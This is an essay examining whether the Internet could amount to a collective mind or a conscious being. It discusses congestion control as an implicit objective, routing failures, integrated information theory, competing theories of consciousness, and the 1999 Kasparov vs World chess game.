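The Internet consists of more than 75,000 networks, run separately by access providers, universities, companies and governments. Neighbouring networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach and through which other networks. Each operator sets its own policy for choosing among these routes. Operators usually prefer a route through a customer, who pays them to carry traffic, to one through a provider, whom they would have to pay, even if the provider's route is shorter.

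Such policies can conflict. Suppose that networks A, B and C each have a direct link to D, but A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A, as long as that neighbour is using its own direct link. If A uses its direct link, C goes through A. B can then no longer use C's direct link, so it uses its own, and A switches to going through B. C loses its preferred route and returns to its direct link. B then switches to going through C, and A has to return to its direct link, which starts the cycle again. No set of routes satisfies all three, and they can go on switching indefinitely. The usual commercial preferences prevent such loops if every network follows them along with a few related rules. But A, B and C are not jointly maximising any shared quantity, so there is no common measure for deciding which of them should accept a less preferred route.

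Even a network with a single owner can perform badly when each part reacts locally. Kelly's 1995 lecture *Modelling communication networks, present and future* described a telephone network that reroutes a call over two other links when its direct link is full. The detour uses two circuits instead of one, so it blocks more later calls, which then take detours too. With the same demand, the network can settle into a state where it loses few calls or one where it loses many. Near the worst point, accepting one more direct call causes the loss of nearly two later ones.

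Engineers can prevent this, for instance by reserving a few circuits on each link for direct calls. Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician, thought modern networks coped with failures and surges so well that they appeared as "coherent, almost intelligent, organisms". Kelly (2001) later used nearly the same sentence in *Mathematical Modelling of the Internet* but ended it with "coherent, self-regulating systems", which seems the better description.

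### Is it big enough?

The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, were online in 2025. Recent counts of connected devices vary with what they include but generally exceed 20 billion.

Whether the Internet has reached Peter Russell's threshold of ten billion coupled units depends on what counts as a unit. Connected devices passed that number years ago, which shows that connecting ten billion things of some sort is not enough to produce a mind. There are far fewer separately run networks, while the main chip in a single recent phone has more than ten billion transistors. Russell was counting people, and on that count the threshold remains untested. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over ten billion in the 2080s. A threshold of this kind can't be checked until someone specifies both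 the unit and how tightly the units must be coupled.

### An objective that nobody wrote down

In 1986 the Internet had a series of "congestion collapses". Overloaded routers discarded packets, the senders sent them again, and the links stayed busy while little useful data got through. In 1988 Van Jacobson, a researcher at Berkeley, published a remedy that became part of TCP, the software that runs on the sending and receiving computers and manages most transfers.

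In the classic version, called Reno, a sender allows itself a limited number of unacknowledged packets at a time, known as its window, W. After each round trip without a loss it applies the rule

W ← W + 1

and after a loss

W ← W / 2

A sender keeps speeding up until a router discards a packet, then slows down sharply. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes the underlying problem as getting millions of computers with no direct contact to share links in a moderately fair way.

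It is surprising that this works, because a sender knows neither the capacity of the links nor how many others are using them. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025), in *Contracts*, point out that a sender competing with three others would observe exactly the same thing if a single rival imitated all three, although its fair share would be a quarter in the first case and a half in the second. It works because all senders on a congested link experience roughly the same rate of loss, and the Reno rule ties each sender's speed to that rate.

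The relation is easy to work out. Between losses the window climbs from W/2 to W, which takes W/2 round trips at an average window of 3W/4. The sender thus transmits about 3W²/8 packets for each one it loses, so the fraction lost is p = 8/(3W²). If a round trip takes T seconds, the average sending rate x is

x = (3W/4) / T ≈ 1.22 / (T √p)

With one packet lost in 10,000 and a round trip of a tenth of a second, a sender transmits about 1,220 packets, or 15 megabits, per second. The losses act as a signal to all the senders. If a link's capacity halves, the loss rate has to quadruple before the same senders slow down enough to fit.

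Jacobson wanted to stop the collapses, not to maximise anything. But his 1988 paper cited mathematical work by Kelly and others, and according to REF's *Design and optimization of communication networks*, this prompted Kelly to ask whether such algorithms could be understood as solving a large optimisation problem. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) showed in *Rate control in communication networks* that generalised versions of the increase-and-decrease rule settle at an optimum for the whole system. They called the quantity being maximised the network's "implicit objective function".

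To state it, give each sender s a utility U_s(x_s), a number that rises with its rate x_s but rises more slowly as the rate gets higher. The problem is then to

maximise Σ U_s(x_s), such that the rates on each link add up to no more than its capacity.

*A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms* (Low, 2003) extended the analysis to versions of TCP already in use, including Reno. Reno's utility is −1/(T²x), up to a constant factor. As *Control of communication networks* (2008) explains, a sender that maximised this utility minus its lost packets would choose exactly the rate given by the square-root formula.

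### Two links and three flows

A small case shows what such an objective does. Two links, each of capacity 1, form a line. One long flow crosses both, and each link also carries one short flow of its own. If the long flow has rate x, each short flow can have at most 1 − x. With logarithmic utility, the total is

ln x + 2 ln(1 − x)

which is highest when 1/x = 2/(1 − x), so x = 1/3. The long flow gets a third of each link and the short flows get two-thirds.

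Other objectives divide the same links differently.

| What the senders jointly maximise | Long flow | Each short flow |
|---|---|---|
| Total traffic | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Reno's utility, equal round-trip times | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Reno's utility, long flow's round trip twice as long | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| The lowest rate anyone gets | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Maximising total traffic would shut out the long flow, because each unit it sends displaces two units of other people's traffic. The logarithm prevents this because it falls without limit as a rate approaches zero.

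Nobody needs to know the whole network to find these rates. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, let each link set a price and adjust it by supply and demand:

price ← price + γ (traffic − capacity)

where γ is a small step size and the price can't fall below zero. Each sender adds up the prices along its path and picks the rate that gives it the most utility after paying. With logarithmic utility, that rate is 1 divided by the total price. If both links start at a price of 1, the long flow sends 1/2 and the short flows send 1 each, so each link faces a demand of 1.5 and raises its price. At a price of 3/2 the long flow pays 3 and sends 1/3, the short flows pay 3/2 and send 2/3, and demand equals capacity. IISc's *Resource allocation in networks*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same prices directly.

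This basic scheme would not run on the Internet, because it requires links and senders to exchange prices and rates. In practice, packet loss or delay takes the place of the price.

At the optimum, a link's price is also the amount by which total utility would rise per unit of extra capacity on that link, so adding 0.01 to the capacity of one of the links above would raise the total by about 0.015. This makes the price closely analogous to ∂E/∂w, the derivative used to train neural networks. The Internet therefore does have a unified objective for sending rates, and one can in principle attach a useful number to a cable between two data centres. The first two objections to Vinge's idea are too strong if they deny this.

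### How far that objective reaches

Utility in this objective depends only on sending rates, so a surgeon's video link and a batch of junk mail count equally if they have the same rate and round-trip time. A network could maximise total utility even if every file it carried were worthless.

Congestion control also learns very little, unlike the networks of selfish agents and yielding springs. A TCP sender adjusts its window during a transfer and then mostly discards it, and the links' capacities stay the same throughout. If the same rush-hour traffic returns the next evening, the senders have to find their rates again, and they do it no better than before.

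Even for sending rates, the mathematics fits today's Internet less well than it fitted the Internet of the 1990s, because it assumes that all senders respond to the same kind of signal. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) names CUBIC, a successor to Reno that responds to packet loss, as the dominant algorithm. But Google's BBR, which relies more on delay and on how fast data is getting through, is also widely used, and YouTube runs a recent version of it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2007) found in *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Congestion Control* that when protocols respond to different signals, the network still has an equilibrium under mild assumptions but may no longer maximise total utility. Using simulations and analysis, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2006) found in *Heterogeneous congestion control* that the outcome could depend on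 router settings and on the order in which transfers began.

Senders may not even compete much any more. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) argue that competition between congestion-control algorithms seldom determines how much bandwidth each sender gets. Most transfers are too short to be affected, video streams need only a limited rate, and access providers hold customers to the speed they have paid for. Among 4,133 usable speed tests from June 2023, all but 35 had some other likely limit, such as the application itself, or seemed to run over a cellular link. The researchers present this as initial evidence, and speed tests are not typical traffic. If they are right, contracts and company policies now determine most of how bandwidth is divided, and the implicit objective has only a small effect. Google, for example, uses a central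 program to assign bandwidth to applications inside its private network.

### Programs that do learn from the web

Search engines and recommendation systems learn from feedback on an enormous scale. If people keep skipping the second search result to click on the third, the program can move the third up, after allowing for people's tendency to click on whatever is near the top. A company can also show a changed program to one user in a hundred and keep the change if a chosen measure improves. The feedback may be noisy, but the program has a record of which list it showed and what happened next, which makes credit assignment manageable.

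This is much closer to the error-correcting loop that Bollen and Heylighen found missing from the web in the 1990s. Each such system has a standard of success, a training signal and a long record of past behaviour to learn from. Somebody has to choose the standard. In 2012, for example, YouTube began to favour videos that people spent longer watching over those that attracted clicks. From the same collection of videos, the system then recommended different ones to the same viewers, because the company had changed its standard for a good recommendation.

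The owners' standards do not combine into a single standard for the Internet. If somebody looking for a recipe spends an extra twenty minutes on a video site, the site's program may record a success. A search engine might have counted it a success to send that person to a written recipe in ten seconds, and a newspaper would have preferred to sell them a subscription. One party's gain also does not reliably raise the total, whereas it did in Watson and colleagues' symmetric networks. Only one page can be at the top of the search results, so its gain is a loss for the page it displaces.

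A dominant search engine does, to some extent, impose a common standard on the web. Publishers study which pages rank well and write more of the same, so the ranking program influences pages that its owner never touches. But publishers also learn to rank well without satisfying the reader, for instance by padding articles with popular search terms, and the search company then changes the program to catch them. Both sides can become more skilled at this without the web as a whole becoming better at anything. And to the extent that a single company's program did organise the web, the learner would be that program, which engineers built and trained for the purpose.

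### What the Internet stores and loses

The Internet holds information for very different lengths of time. A packet may wait in a router's queue for a few milliseconds, and a routing table may change from one minute to the next. Web pages can last for decades, but many do not. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported on nearly a million pages sampled from a large public archive of the web. By October 2023, 38 per cent of the pages from 2013 were no longer accessible, compared with 8 per cent of those from earlier in 2023. A quarter of all the sampled pages from 2013 to 2023 were gone. Pew also found that 54 per cent of the Wikipedia articles it examined had at least one dead link among their references.

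If pages disappeared at a constant rate, losing 38 per cent in ten years would mean losing half in about fourteen and a half years. The early losses are faster than that, so many pages seem to vanish almost at once while the rest last longer. Archived copies make up for some of this loss. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had saved a trillion pages. But a dead link still points to the missing page, and the reader has to think of looking in the archive.

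Brains forget a great deal, as the Internet does, and are probably better for it. The two differ more in what causes the forgetting. A connection in a brain tends to weaken when activity stops supporting it, but a web page can disappear while a thousand people still rely on it, because its owner went bankrupt, stopped paying for the address or redesigned the site.

A better test of integrated memory is to change a stored record and see whether the rest of the system acts differently. Most web pages fail this test. Correcting an online recipe affects the people who read it, and perhaps a few who copy it. Routing records can pass it. In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered Internet providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom created a false route for some of YouTube's addresses. The route was meant for its own customers, but it leaked to a neighbouring network and then to others.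 Because routers prefer the most specific route they have, and this was the most specific, much of the world's YouTube traffic was heading for Pakistan within minutes. Fixing the problem took about two hours.

One wrong entry had therefore guided routers on several continents, which is quite a strong form of integrated memory. The objection that a computer network lacks such memory is false as a general claim. But the routers could not detect that the entry was wrong. Millions of people could not watch their videos, and this failure affected the routers only through engineers, who noticed it, announced better routes and cut off the source of the false one. People supplied the standard for judging what the network remembered. Similarly, when text on the web became training data for language models, developers supplied the explicit objective of predicting the next piece of text.

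### Do users and markets supply the rest?

A defender of Vinge can fairly object that we have considered each part of the system separately and found only that no single part is a mind. Vinge's proposal included the network's users. Perhaps users supply the goals, markets assign credit and search engines provide recall, so that the whole system has what each part lacks.

The combination can do some things that the parts can't. TCP never adds capacity to a crowded link, but a provider with annoyed customers has a reason to. Brown and colleagues report that many providers upgrade their links to other networks early enough to keep them below 60 to 70 per cent full. When traffic grew in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, networks at exchange points in Europe and the United States increased the capacity of their connections by up to 20 per cent. Heavy use led to stronger connections, much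 as in Hebb's rule, and owners could judge which connections were worth strengthening by the money from customers. This amounts to a slow learning process for the Internet's topology, without a central planner.

Money is nevertheless a peculiar standard. It goes to thousands of separate owners, and an upgrade that would benefit everyone can wait while they argue over who should pay. During a dispute between Netflix and Comcast, the links between the two companies were overloaded, and customers got poor video until the companies reached a commercial agreement in 2014. Harm that doesn't show up in anyone's accounts may never be repaired. A vanished page wastes a little of each former reader's time but usually costs its former owner nothing, which is probably why preserving pages fell largely to a charity.

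Economists have proved that, under idealised conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. One condition is that nobody imposes unpriced costs on others, as senders of junk mail do. Even when the conditions hold, many different outcomes meet the standard, and the market does not rank them. In the two-link example above, giving all the capacity to the short flows meets it, and so does an equal split. Congestion control produces one particular division because its designers built the same rule into millions of computers, but the economy has no comparable rule.

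Computer networks deserve only part of the credit for collective intelligence, because people, prices and libraries could together do what no individual could long before networks existed. The Internet has made that arrangement faster and much cheaper to use. Anybody can now find an obscure fact in seconds, which is a real gain in collective intelligence, but the gain is spread over billions of people who use such facts for their own purposes.

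The Internet passes one version of the test for agency, because it can reach the same result by a different route when something blocks the first one. If a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable, routers find other paths, usually within minutes, and most packets still arrive. However, engineers chose that result and wrote the rules for finding new paths. It is hard to name any wider goal of the Internet and its users that is definite enough to be blocked in the same way.

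## Whether the Internet is conscious

Cutting a cable can show whether the Internet reroutes its packets, but not whether it experiences anything. Christof Koch, the neuroscientist who used the example of a dreamer to argue that consciousness doesn't require action, has taken the possibility of a conscious Internet more seriously than most scientists. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) reports his view: "Could it be conscious? In principle, yes it can."

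### Transistors and synapses

Koch made his best-known argument for Internet consciousness in a 2013 interview with WIRED, which Carvalho (2014) quotes. He estimated that the Internet links about 10 billion computers, each with a couple of billion transistors. That makes at least 10^19 transistors, compared with roughly 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons) in a human brain. He acknowledged that neurons are connected all the time, while computers on a packet-switched network have no permanent connections and switch rapidly between partners. Still, he said that under his "version of panpsychism", the view that mind is a basic feature of the physical world, it feels like something to be the Internet. If the network went down, he said, it would feel nothing, as he does in dreamless sleep.

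A large number of transistors is, by itself, very little evidence of consciousness. A warehouse of 100,000 phones, all switched off, has as many transistors as a brain has synapses. Storage and communications capacity is weak evidence too. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski predicted in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006) that the Internet and its search engines would overtake the brain's capacity for both by 2015. That date has passed, and whether or not he was right about capacity, the question of whether the Internet is conscious is no closer to being answered.

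Koch doesn't think numbers are enough either, and says that a conscious system must also be connected in the right way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett focused on this condition in his reply in Slate. He agreed that the Internet could serve as the physical basis for a planetary mind, but thought its architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". The connections in a brain are organised for specific purposes, and even human and chimpanzee brains are organised differently. The Internet's engineers had other purposes, so it would be quite a coincidence if they had given it the features that make a brain conscious. The coincidence would be smaller if consciousness needs only something general, such as plenty of feedback, which engineers might easily have supplied without meaning to.

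Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, thought Dennett had conceded too much. On Science 2.0, he asked why ecosystems aren't conscious if complexity is all it takes, and which principle Koch meant by "in principle". Pigliucci suspects that consciousness also depends on what a system is made of. A computer can simulate every reaction in photosynthesis without producing any sugar, and he thinks consciousness may likewise be a biological process that a simulation wouldn't reproduce. He also endorsed the physicist Sean Carroll's point, made to Slate, that nothing like the natural selection that produced brains is driving the Internet toward consciousness.

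Carroll's point is a good reason not to expect the Internet to be conscious, but a weaker reason to rule it out. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and nobody has established why some of what they do is accompanied by experience. Making progress on the question requires a theory of which kinds of connection matter for consciousness.

### What phi measures

Koch's condition about connections comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed and Koch has helped to extend. The theory bases its requirements for a conscious physical system on features that every experience seems to have. One feature is unity. A person who sees a red triangle sees its colour and shape together, rather than a colourless triangle and a separate, shapeless patch of red.

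The theory measures consciousness by phi, the information in a whole system beyond what its parts contain separately. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2017) illustrates this with photodiodes, which detect whether it is light or dark. One photodiode has two states and so carries hardly any information. A camera with a million of them has 2^1,000,000 possible states and so carries vastly more. But each photodiode responds only to its own piece of the scene, so the camera integrates nothing and its phi is zero. If the camera's sensor were cut in half, each half could respond just as before.

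Engel and Malone give the formula

φ = Σ_k H(M_k,0 | M_k,1) − H(X_0 | X_1)

H measures uncertainty in bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has an H of 1. X_0 and X_1 are the states of the whole system at an earlier and a later time. H(X_0 | X_1) is the uncertainty about the earlier state that remains for someone who knows the later one. M_k,0 and M_k,1 are the states of part k at the same two times, and the sum is the total uncertainty that remains when one looks at each part alone. Phi is therefore the information about the earlier state that one gets from the whole system beyond what the parts give separately.

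The amount of integrated information in a system depends on how one divides it, so Tononi's definition uses the division into the two parts that are most independent of each other. Without this rule, two unconnected networks could together get a high score if the division ran through the middle of one of them.

Two units that are each 0 or 1 at random are enough to show the formula at work.

| How the two units behave | Bits unexplained by the parts | Bits unexplained by the whole | Phi |
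|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to its own flickering light | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each repeats its own last state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each copies the other's last state | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both respond to one flickering light, one of them a step late | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the units copy each other, each unit's present state gives no information about its own past, but the two states together reveal the whole past. The last row shows that a positive phi does not prove that the units affect each other. Neither unit affects the other there, but phi is 1 because the late unit now shows what the prompt unit showed one step earlier.

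### Three studies of groups

Engel and Malone, then both at MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, used phi to study groups of people and computers. Tononi's definition of phi requires a complete model of how a system changes state. Nobody has such a model for a group of people, so Engel and Malone estimated phi from records of who was active and when.

Their first study used 68 groups of four people, who had worked on tasks such as brainstorming and visual puzzles. The researchers recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second in groups that talked face to face, and who sent each message in groups that used text chat. They calculated phi from these records, ignoring what people said. Phi correlated with how well a group did across the whole range of tasks (r = 0.37) and accounted for about 14 per cent of the differences in performance between groups.

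The second study covered 999 of Wikipedia's "vital articles" and measured phi among each article's editors in the 30, 60 and 90 days before its quality rating changed. Higher-rated articles tended to have higher phi among their editors, but the association was weak, between 0.07 and 0.13 on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly. After the researchers controlled for the number of editors and how often each one edited, a link remained but was inconsistent. Articles with the second-highest rating had clearly higher phi than those with the lowest, but articles with the highest rating did not differ significantly from those with the lowest.

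For their third study, Engel and Malone used recordings of Internet traffic from a monitor on one backbone link in San Jose, a high-capacity line that carries traffic between many networks. They took one minute of traffic about every six months over six years, starting in 2008. Between 200,000 and 1.6 million machines sent packets in each of these minutes, far too many for the calculation, so the researchers drew samples of, for example, 100 machines. They usually built a sample by following packets from one machine to the next, so that its machines communicated with each other. Then they divided the minute into 100-millisecond steps and noted which machines sent anything in each step.

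Every sample started with the same number of machines, so the Internet's growth alone does not explain why phi rose over the six years. Phi rose with three of the four sampling methods, but not with the fourth, which picked machines completely at random. Engel and Malone had expected this, because a hundred machines drawn from several hundred thousand would seldom communicate much with each other.

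New hardware at the recording site caused a drop in phi between September 2011 and March 2012, and the upward trend includes a statistical correction for it. The software at first failed or gave an impossible value in 67 per cent of cases. In those cases, the researchers removed the 5 per cent of machines whose activity varied least and tried again, about twice on average, so many of the final samples had slightly fewer than 100 machines. Machines that hardly vary contribute little to phi, so these removals probably didn't create the trend.

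### Why packet times cannot settle the matter

The rise is a real finding about Internet traffic, but the quantity measured is only loosely related to the one that integrated information theory identifies with consciousness. Engel and Malone's method detects dependence between the times when machines send packets, as in the last row of the table. Suppose a server outside the sample sends an update to two computers, and one receives it a tenth of a second after the other. If both reply, their packet times will be related even though neither computer has affected the other.

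Many of the relationships in the samples were presumably causal, but they may not have been interesting. A computer receiving a file acknowledges packets as they arrive, so the sender's activity predicts the receiver's and vice versa. Even with the number of machines held constant, the later samples could have contained more of these exchanges if the machines were busier, perhaps because more people were streaming video.

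The method also departs from the theory, which requires checking every way to divide a system in two to find the two most independent parts. There are 2^99 − 1 ways to divide 100 machines, or about 6 × 10^29, so Engel and Malone treated each machine as a separate part instead. They were able to compare the two methods on Wikipedia articles with 14 or fewer editors. The shortcut gave higher values, but the results correlated well (r = 0.83). This supports using the shortcut for small groups, but it was not tested this way on the Internet.

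Engel and Malone say that their results don't prove that groups can be conscious. They suggest only that if the Internet is conscious in some sense, one might expect its consciousness to have increased. A rising phi is consistent with that, but also with many explanations that don't involve consciousness.

### What the theory itself says about the Internet

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, give a much less encouraging answer than Koch's interviews did. Their favourite example is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. It has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report any loss of consciousness, although they walk unsteadily and slur their speech. The theory attributes this to how the neurons are wired. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, like the photodiodes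 in a camera, while the specialised areas of the cerebral cortex constantly affect one another. If so many neurons can contribute nothing to a person's experience, the Internet's 10^19 transistors are not evidence that it is conscious.

In the full theory, phi measures physical cause and effect. To find it, one would set a system's elements to each of their possible states, hold everything outside the system fixed, and observe what followed. Recordings of undisturbed traffic cannot replace this test. Because phi measures cause and effect, the two sensors watching one light would score zero. The theory also requires feedback loops, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, so it holds that a network whose signals run strictly one way has no consciousness, however clever its output.

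Under integrated information theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on its hardware, not the software it runs. Tononi and Koch argue that simulating a brain wouldn't make a computer conscious, just as simulating a star doesn't bend space around the computer. Because each transistor in a digital chip affects only a few others, they suspect that a computer consists of many tiny separate systems, each with very low phi, the theory's measure of integrated information.

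Tononi and Koch discuss the Internet in an endnote to their 2015 paper "Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?". If each computer were treated as a single element that signals to others whether it is on, and those signals raised or lowered each computer's own chance of being on, the network could in principle have high phi, the theory's measure of integrated information. But they write that this is "certainly not the way the Internet works right now". At the level of transistors, they doubt that a large integrated system would form within one computer, let alone across many. This is hard to reconcile with what Koch told WIRED two years earlier. He may have changed his mind, or his version of panpsychism may have gone further than the theory did. The endnote's conclusion is an informed guess, since nobody can calculate phi for anything as large as the Internet.

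### The rule that only the maximum counts

A conversation links two brains, so the pair of people has some phi of its own. The theory avoids counting the pair as a third mind through an exclusion rule, which says that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. The phi of a talking pair is much lower than that of either brain, so there are only two minds. Tononi and Koch apply the same reasoning to the United States and conclude that its 300 million citizens have no collective experience. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Koch extends it to ant colonies, crowds and corporations. He regards a government's ability to start a war as a power over the outside world, not the kind of internal causation that makes an experience.

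Tononi and Koch imagine a device that links two brains more and more closely. Under the rule, once the phi of the pair exceeded that of each brain, both people's minds would vanish and a single new mind would replace them. Conversely, the theory predicts that if a surgeon gradually weakened the 200 million fibres between the halves of one brain, one mind would suddenly become two. The philosopher Philip Goff applies the rule to the Internet, concluding that if society and its connections ever became more integrated than a human brain, people's brains would no longer be conscious in their own right and would be "mere cogs" in a larger conscious entity.

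Engel and Malone consider this a reason to weaken the rule. Under the current version, a person could lose consciousness without any change in their own brain, just because the system around them had become slightly more integrated. They prefer a version that allows conscious people to belong to a conscious group.

If the exclusion rule is right, though, anyone who is having an experience of their own can conclude that the conscious part of their brain does not belong to a larger conscious whole. The Internet and its users could therefore not form one conscious being while the users themselves are conscious, and the same applies to Vinge's network with its "associated users." The rule does not exclude a mind made up only of machines, because such a mind would not overlap with any brain. The objection to that possibility is the low phi of digital hardware.

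### Aaronson's grids

These verdicts depend on phi being a measure of consciousness, which is open to question. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that some very simple circuits would have enormous phi. One of his examples was a circuit that corrects errors in stored data. Under the theory, a big enough version would apparently be far more conscious than any person.

Tononi accepted the conclusion and, according to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, replied that even a flat square grid of "exclusive or" gates, each connected to its neighbours, would be conscious. The phi of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with four times as many gates has about twice the phi. Gates of the same kind arranged in a single line would have a tiny phi, however long the line was.

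Tononi defended this by arguing that intuition is a poor judge, since for millennia people found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. He said a theory should be tested against established facts, such as that consciousness depends on the cortex and not the cerebellum, and that it disappears in dreamless sleep. He also argued that looking at a blank wall is a richer experience than it seems, because the viewer is aware of countless positions and their distances and directions from one another. A grid, he said, has a physical structure that matches those relations.

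Aaronson compared the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. Nobody would take that reading as a discovery about heat, because boiling water and ice are among the cases that give the word "heat" its meaning. He also thought Tononi used evidence inconsistently. Tononi dismisses as implausible the idea that the cerebellum might have a rich consciousness of its own that the rest of the brain can't report, but he doesn't let his critics dismiss the conscious grid in the same way. As for the blank wall, Aaronson said that a rope also looks structured to anyone who stares at it, yet under the theory, a line of gates isn't conscious.

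The objection about the cerebellum seems to me the strongest of these in substance, but it does not refute the theory.

Integrated information theory has less support than its proponents claim, because the same standard has to apply to the cerebellum and to a grid of identical logic gates. If a large enough grid can have a higher phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, than a brain, then the Internet could also have a high phi without resembling a mind in any other way.

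Many researchers share Aaronson's doubts. In 2023, more than a hundred of them signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, and the two sides argued further in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Other researchers still use the theory, and *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) applies it to AI.

### The functionalist case

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system's parts do for one another, not on what they are made of. On that view, neither digital hardware nor the exclusion rule prevents a network from being conscious.

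The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel took this line of thought furthest when he argued in a 2015 paper that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He begins with creatures that most materialists would accept as conscious, such as rabbits, and moves on to imaginary aliens. One species looks like woolly mammoths and behaves much as people do, but has millions of tiny insects in its head instead of neurons. None of the insects is clever, and the animal's intelligent behaviour comes from their interactions. It would seem prejudiced to deny that the animal is conscious just because of the insects. Another species has a body in separate pieces that communicate by light, so being in one piece can't be essential either.

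Schwitzgebel then asks what the United States lacks. Its citizens exchange a huge amount of information, and the country defends its borders, responds to threats, keeps track of its population and issues statements about its intentions. Engel and Malone summarise the challenge as saying that anyone who accepts that the aliens are conscious but denies that groups of people are is either inconsistent or excluding groups by definition. Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that the country is conscious, and he allows that some readers will take the conclusion as a reason to doubt materialism.

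The argument is hard to dismiss, but it compares stupid insects with intelligent citizens. The alien's intelligence has to come from how its insects interact. When the United States issues a statement, intelligent people have written it, and much of what looks like the country's understanding is theirs. The case for the Internet is even weaker, because it has no government to speak or act for it as a whole.

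Global workspace theory is more specific about which functions matter. Koch describes it in Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, although he favours its rival. Most of the brain's work is local and unconscious, such as adjusting posture. According to the theory, pieces of information compete for a shared workspace that holds only one at a time. The brain broadcasts the winner to other systems, such as those for language, planning and memory, and this broadcast makes the information conscious.

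The theory's supporters would probably say that the Internet broadcasts plenty of information but has no workspace. The false route that sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan spread to routers around the world, but it displaced only other routes to the same addresses. Routers went on handling hundreds of thousands of other routes and billions of unrelated messages. Nothing forces all this traffic through a limited space where one item displaces the rest. A worldwide news story comes a little closer, since it crowds out other stories and many people act on it, but most of the network carries on as before. Engineers could in principle build a workspace into a network, and under this theory, unlike Tononi's, a workspace built in software would count.

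Neither theory has enough support to decide the question. Six laboratories tested them against each other in a project that supporters of both helped design, and *Nature* published the results in 2025. The researchers recorded brain activity from 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchronisation among areas at the back of the cortex, but the researchers didn't find it. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and this was mostly missing. Some of each theory's other predictions matched the results better. The experiment tested details of human vision, so it couldn't show whether either theory applies to a computer network.

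### Could a network mind go unnoticed?

Koch has said that the surest sign of a conscious Internet would be independent behaviour, but his own theory makes that test doubtful. Tononi and Koch argue that two networks could give the same response to every input while one had high phi and the other none, so behaviour can't show whether a network is conscious. A conscious system, such as a grid of logic gates, might also do nothing remarkable. If they are right, a network could be conscious without anyone noticing.

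The possibility matters in practice. Koch suggested to Slate that a large power failure might be something like pain to a conscious Internet. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* warns that people might mistreat AI systems that feel, or spend limited resources caring for systems that feel nothing. The same risks would apply to a network. But nobody knows which events would hurt or please such a mind, so the mere possibility that it exists gives no guidance about what to do.

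The same reply does not work for intelligence, so a defender of Vinge cannot use it to say that the Internet has already woken up without our noticing. Koch writes in Scientific American that intelligence is about doing and consciousness is about being. Experience could be entirely private, but a superhuman ability has to affect something, such as which problems get solved or who wins a contest. Brette, a neuroscientist who has criticised the theory, adds that no amount of phi gives a system a goal. Even proof that the Internet was conscious would therefore not show that it could do anything or was trying to do anything.

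Vinge warned that people could mistake a superhuman intelligence for a force of nature, and a clever enough network might even hide. Hiding would be difficult, though, because engineers sometimes notice very small irregularities. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a back door in a widely used compression program after he noticed that logins were taking half a second too long. Other intrusions have gone undetected for years, so the absence of reports doesn't rule out a hidden intelligence. Still, anyone who believes in one has to name an effect it has that people and ordinary software don't explain. People could recognize such an effect without testing the network for consciousness, as they did when chess programs won games.

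## Kasparov against the World, and when a crowd counts as one agent

Chess can test networks of people as well as programs. From June to October 1999, tens of thousands of people teamed up over the Internet to play one game against Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world. They lost, but the position was still a draw after 53 moves. Vinge's network included its "associated users", so this game tests his idea better than anything cables and routers do by themselves.

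### How the World chose its moves

Microsoft ran the game on its gaming website, with Kasparov playing white and the "World Team" playing black. According to Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), Kasparov's move appeared at 3 p.m. New York time every second day, and the team had until nine the next morning to vote on a reply. Players of any skill level could take part, according to Microsoft's opening press release, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999). They could vote for a move that an official coach suggested or for one of their own, and the team played whichever move got the most votes.

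The coaches were four teenagers: Étienne Bacrot (16), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14). All were among the best players of their age but well below Kasparov's level. Each recommended a move independently, and the English grandmaster Danny King commented on the position. Microsoft also provided a bulletin board for discussion.

Microsoft counted more than 3 million visitors to the site. About 50,000 people voted at some point, and about 5,000 on a typical move. Most of them did little analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, and that 10 to 20 members of the bulletin board became regular, respected analysts. (Marko was the team's volunteer editor, so he knew the board well.)

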